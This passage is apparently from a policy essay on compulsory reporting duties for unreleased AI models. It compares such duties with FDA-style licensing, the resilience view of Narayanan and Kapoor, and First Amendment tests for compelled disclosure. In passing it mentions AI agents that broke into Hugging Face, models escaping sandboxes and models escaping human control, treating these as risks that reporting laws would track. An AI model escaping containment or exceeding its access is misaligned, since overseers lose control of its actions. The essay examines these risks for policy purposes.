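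*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a follow-up to a 2023 essay by Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, responds to Hassett with the history of beta blockers, which treat heart disease and high blood pressure. The FDA first approved one, propranolol, in 1968, three years after Europeans could get it, and took years more to approve it for its main uses. The essay cites estimates that delays to beta blockers cost thousands of lives a year. It attributes such delays to officials' incentives, because officials get blamed when an approved drug kills someone but not when patients die waiting for a drug that works, deaths that critics call the "invisible graveyard".

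The essay argues that delaying an AI model could do even more damage, because the same model might help diagnose diseases, find security flaws and speed up research across the economy. A drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, whereas an AI model may be obsolete within 10 to 15 months. Start-ups and university laboratories often can't afford the lawyers and long delays that large companies can.

The point about officials' incentives is convincing, and it would apply to any AI regulator with a veto. But the beta-blocker delays came from the FDA's power over sales, not from the notice that a company files before its first human trial. Officials could also review a report on internal use while the company does work it has to do anyway. If a company files its report on 1 March, the day its staff start using a model, and plans to release the model on 30 April, officials could spend thirty days reading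 the report without delaying any customer. The company would lose time only if it could not use the model in its own research during the review.

How much benefit a rule must bring to be justified therefore depends heavily on whether it delays a model's release. Suppose a thirty-day delay costs a model's users and developer $1 billion, and a disaster involving the model would cost $50 billion. The delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of disaster by at least 2 percentage points. If the developer instead spends $1 million preparing a notice and releases the model on time, the notice has to lower the chance by only 0.002 percentage points. Nobody knows the real figures, but a notice without a wait can be justified by a much smaller benefit than a licence that delays release.

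The essay accepts voluntary testing, information-sharing and a rapid response to specific threats, so on reporting it disagrees with supporters of a disclosure law mainly about whether it should be compulsory. Critics can still worry that a notice requirement will become a licensing requirement, as happened with American drug sales between 1938 and 1962. Carpenter thinks AI rules would be easier to reverse than drug rules, at least for a while, because professions and companies have not yet organised themselves around them. That is somewhat reassuring, though the rules may also be easy to tighten after a scandal.

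### Resilience instead of restriction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a different objection to restricting AI development. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because people and organisations adopted them slowly. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the spread of AI through the economy, which they expect to remain slow. By this reasoning, AI that automated AI research might produce better methods quickly, but society would still have time to adjust.

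Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer resilience, limiting the damage AI does and recovering from it, to restricting who can build powerful models. Restrictions concentrate AI in a few companies, so one failure can do more harm. They would put many defences where attacks arrive. For example, a model asked to write a polite email may be unable to detect that the sender is a fraudster, but an email provider can filter fraudulent messages whichever model wrote them.

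This position is compatible with a duty to report. Their list of resilience measures includes transparency requirements for developers, adverse event reporting, whistleblower protection and early-warning systems. They oppose using such measures as a step towards controlling who may develop AI.

An early warning about an unreleased model adds most to resilience when defenders can fix the problem in weeks. Suppose a developer's new model can find a certain kind of flaw in hospital software, and criminals will have an equally good model three months later. Hospitals need two months to fix the flaw. If the developer reports the ability at once, the hospitals finish a month before the criminals can attack. If the hospitals learn of it only when the model is released two months later, the criminals have a month to attack. But if the repair takes 18 months, as replacing a widely used form of encryption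 easily could, the early report only shortens the dangerous period from 17 months to 15.

Stix and colleagues also want companies and governments to prepare joint emergency plans, and officials can't plan for abilities they don't know about.

The argument from slow adoption is weaker inside an AI company. A hospital may take years to adopt a new model, but the developer's own engineers can start using it the same day. The agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need to be widely adopted first. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on ordinary precautions here, such as monitoring and giving a model no more access than it needs. These precautions are sensible, but outsiders can't tell whether a company has taken them unless it lets someone check.

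Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, go further, arguing that resilience may be impossible against a system more intelligent than people in general. They disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly about whether such a system is coming soon. A duty to report is attractive partly because legislators don't have to settle that disagreement first. Reports would warn the defenders in Narayanan and Kapoor's account and give the regulators in Mark and Scher's evidence for stronger rules.

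### What the First Amendment allows

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects people and companies from being forced to speak, as well as from censorship. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that courts apply to compulsory disclosures:

- **Strict scrutiny** is the usual test for a law that dictates what someone must say. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive.
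- **Intermediate scrutiny** applies to commercial speech, such as information about a product. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and demand no more than necessary.
- ***Zauderer* review**, named after a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, is the most lenient. It covers commercial information that is purely factual and uncontroversial.

Courts have recently made the most lenient test harder to use. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices that California required in crisis pregnancy centres, because abortion is controversial. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, later blocked a law that made social media companies report on how they handled hate speech and misinformation. It also blocked a requirement that online services assess the risks their products posed to children.

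The most useful recent guide is the Ninth Circuit's ruling of 9 November 2026 on two Californian climate laws, described in Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). The court let California require large companies to report the greenhouse gases from their own operations and from the energy they buy. But it blocked a requirement to publish reports on climate-related financial risk, because the reports would force companies to make predictions and value judgements on a politically contested subject. The ruling is preliminary, and both sides can still present their full cases.

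An AI model's training compute, its test scores and the number of times it escaped from a sandbox are facts, like a company's own emissions. A public estimate of the chance that the model will cause a catastrophe is much more like the climate-risk report. California's SB 53 is somewhere in between, since it makes developers publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. A developer could argue that publishing a framework forces it to give opinions about the future. The state could reply that a framework mostly describes the company's existing policies, and that the Ninth Circuit suggested in the social media case that a law may require such descriptions.

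The climate ruling also gives legislators a reason to regulate directly instead of requiring disclosure. The court said that California could have regulated emissions directly, which would have restricted speech less. It also faulted the state for offering no evidence that reports on suppliers' and customers' emissions would reduce those emissions. American legislators often choose disclosure as the gentler option, but a court applying strict scrutiny may prefer a direct safety rule and will want evidence that the reports work.

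Requiring a public report on an unreleased model raises a further difficulty, because nobody can buy the model. In March 2026 a federal judge hearing a lawsuit by xAI declined to block a California law that makes AI developers publish summaries of their training data. According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help consumers choose between models. He still saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. To require public reports on internal models, a state would need a different connection to commerce. It might rely on investors, since the Ninth Circuit accepted in the climate case that they need accurate emissions data, or on customers of the developer's other products. The connection would be weakest for a private company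 with nothing on sale, such as Safe Superintelligence.

Confidential reports to a regulator are probably safer. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, the judge distinguished them from direct disclosure to the public, which generally faces strict scrutiny unless it is commercial speech. In the leading case on reports to government, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies explain large price increases to a state agency. Judge Koh's majority opinion applied intermediate scrutiny. Judge Bea, dissenting in part, thought the requirement to explain pricing should face strict scrutiny. The drugs were already on sale, so the decision doesn't settle what a state may ask about a product that isn't yet on sale. PhRMA (2026), the drug companies' trade association,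 has asked the Supreme Court to review the decision.

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* raises a separate objection to an approval rule, comparing it to a prior restraint, an order that stops speech before anyone hears it. Mark and Scher think courts would probably allow a licence requirement for releasing models if it came with procedural safeguards, partly because the First Amendment probably doesn't protect a model's weights. They expect courts to be much less willing to allow a law that kept AI research secret.

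Legislators could make a reporting law easier to defend, and the reports easier for officials to check, by asking for facts, such as how many hours a model ran without human review, instead of asking how likely the model is to escape human control. The Oregon law suggests that they should also define trade secrets carefully. It requires the agency to publish the reports but generally exempts trade secrets. By May 2020 companies had claimed 4,865 trade secrets in 1,112 reports, and as of the 2025 decision the state had never published any of them.
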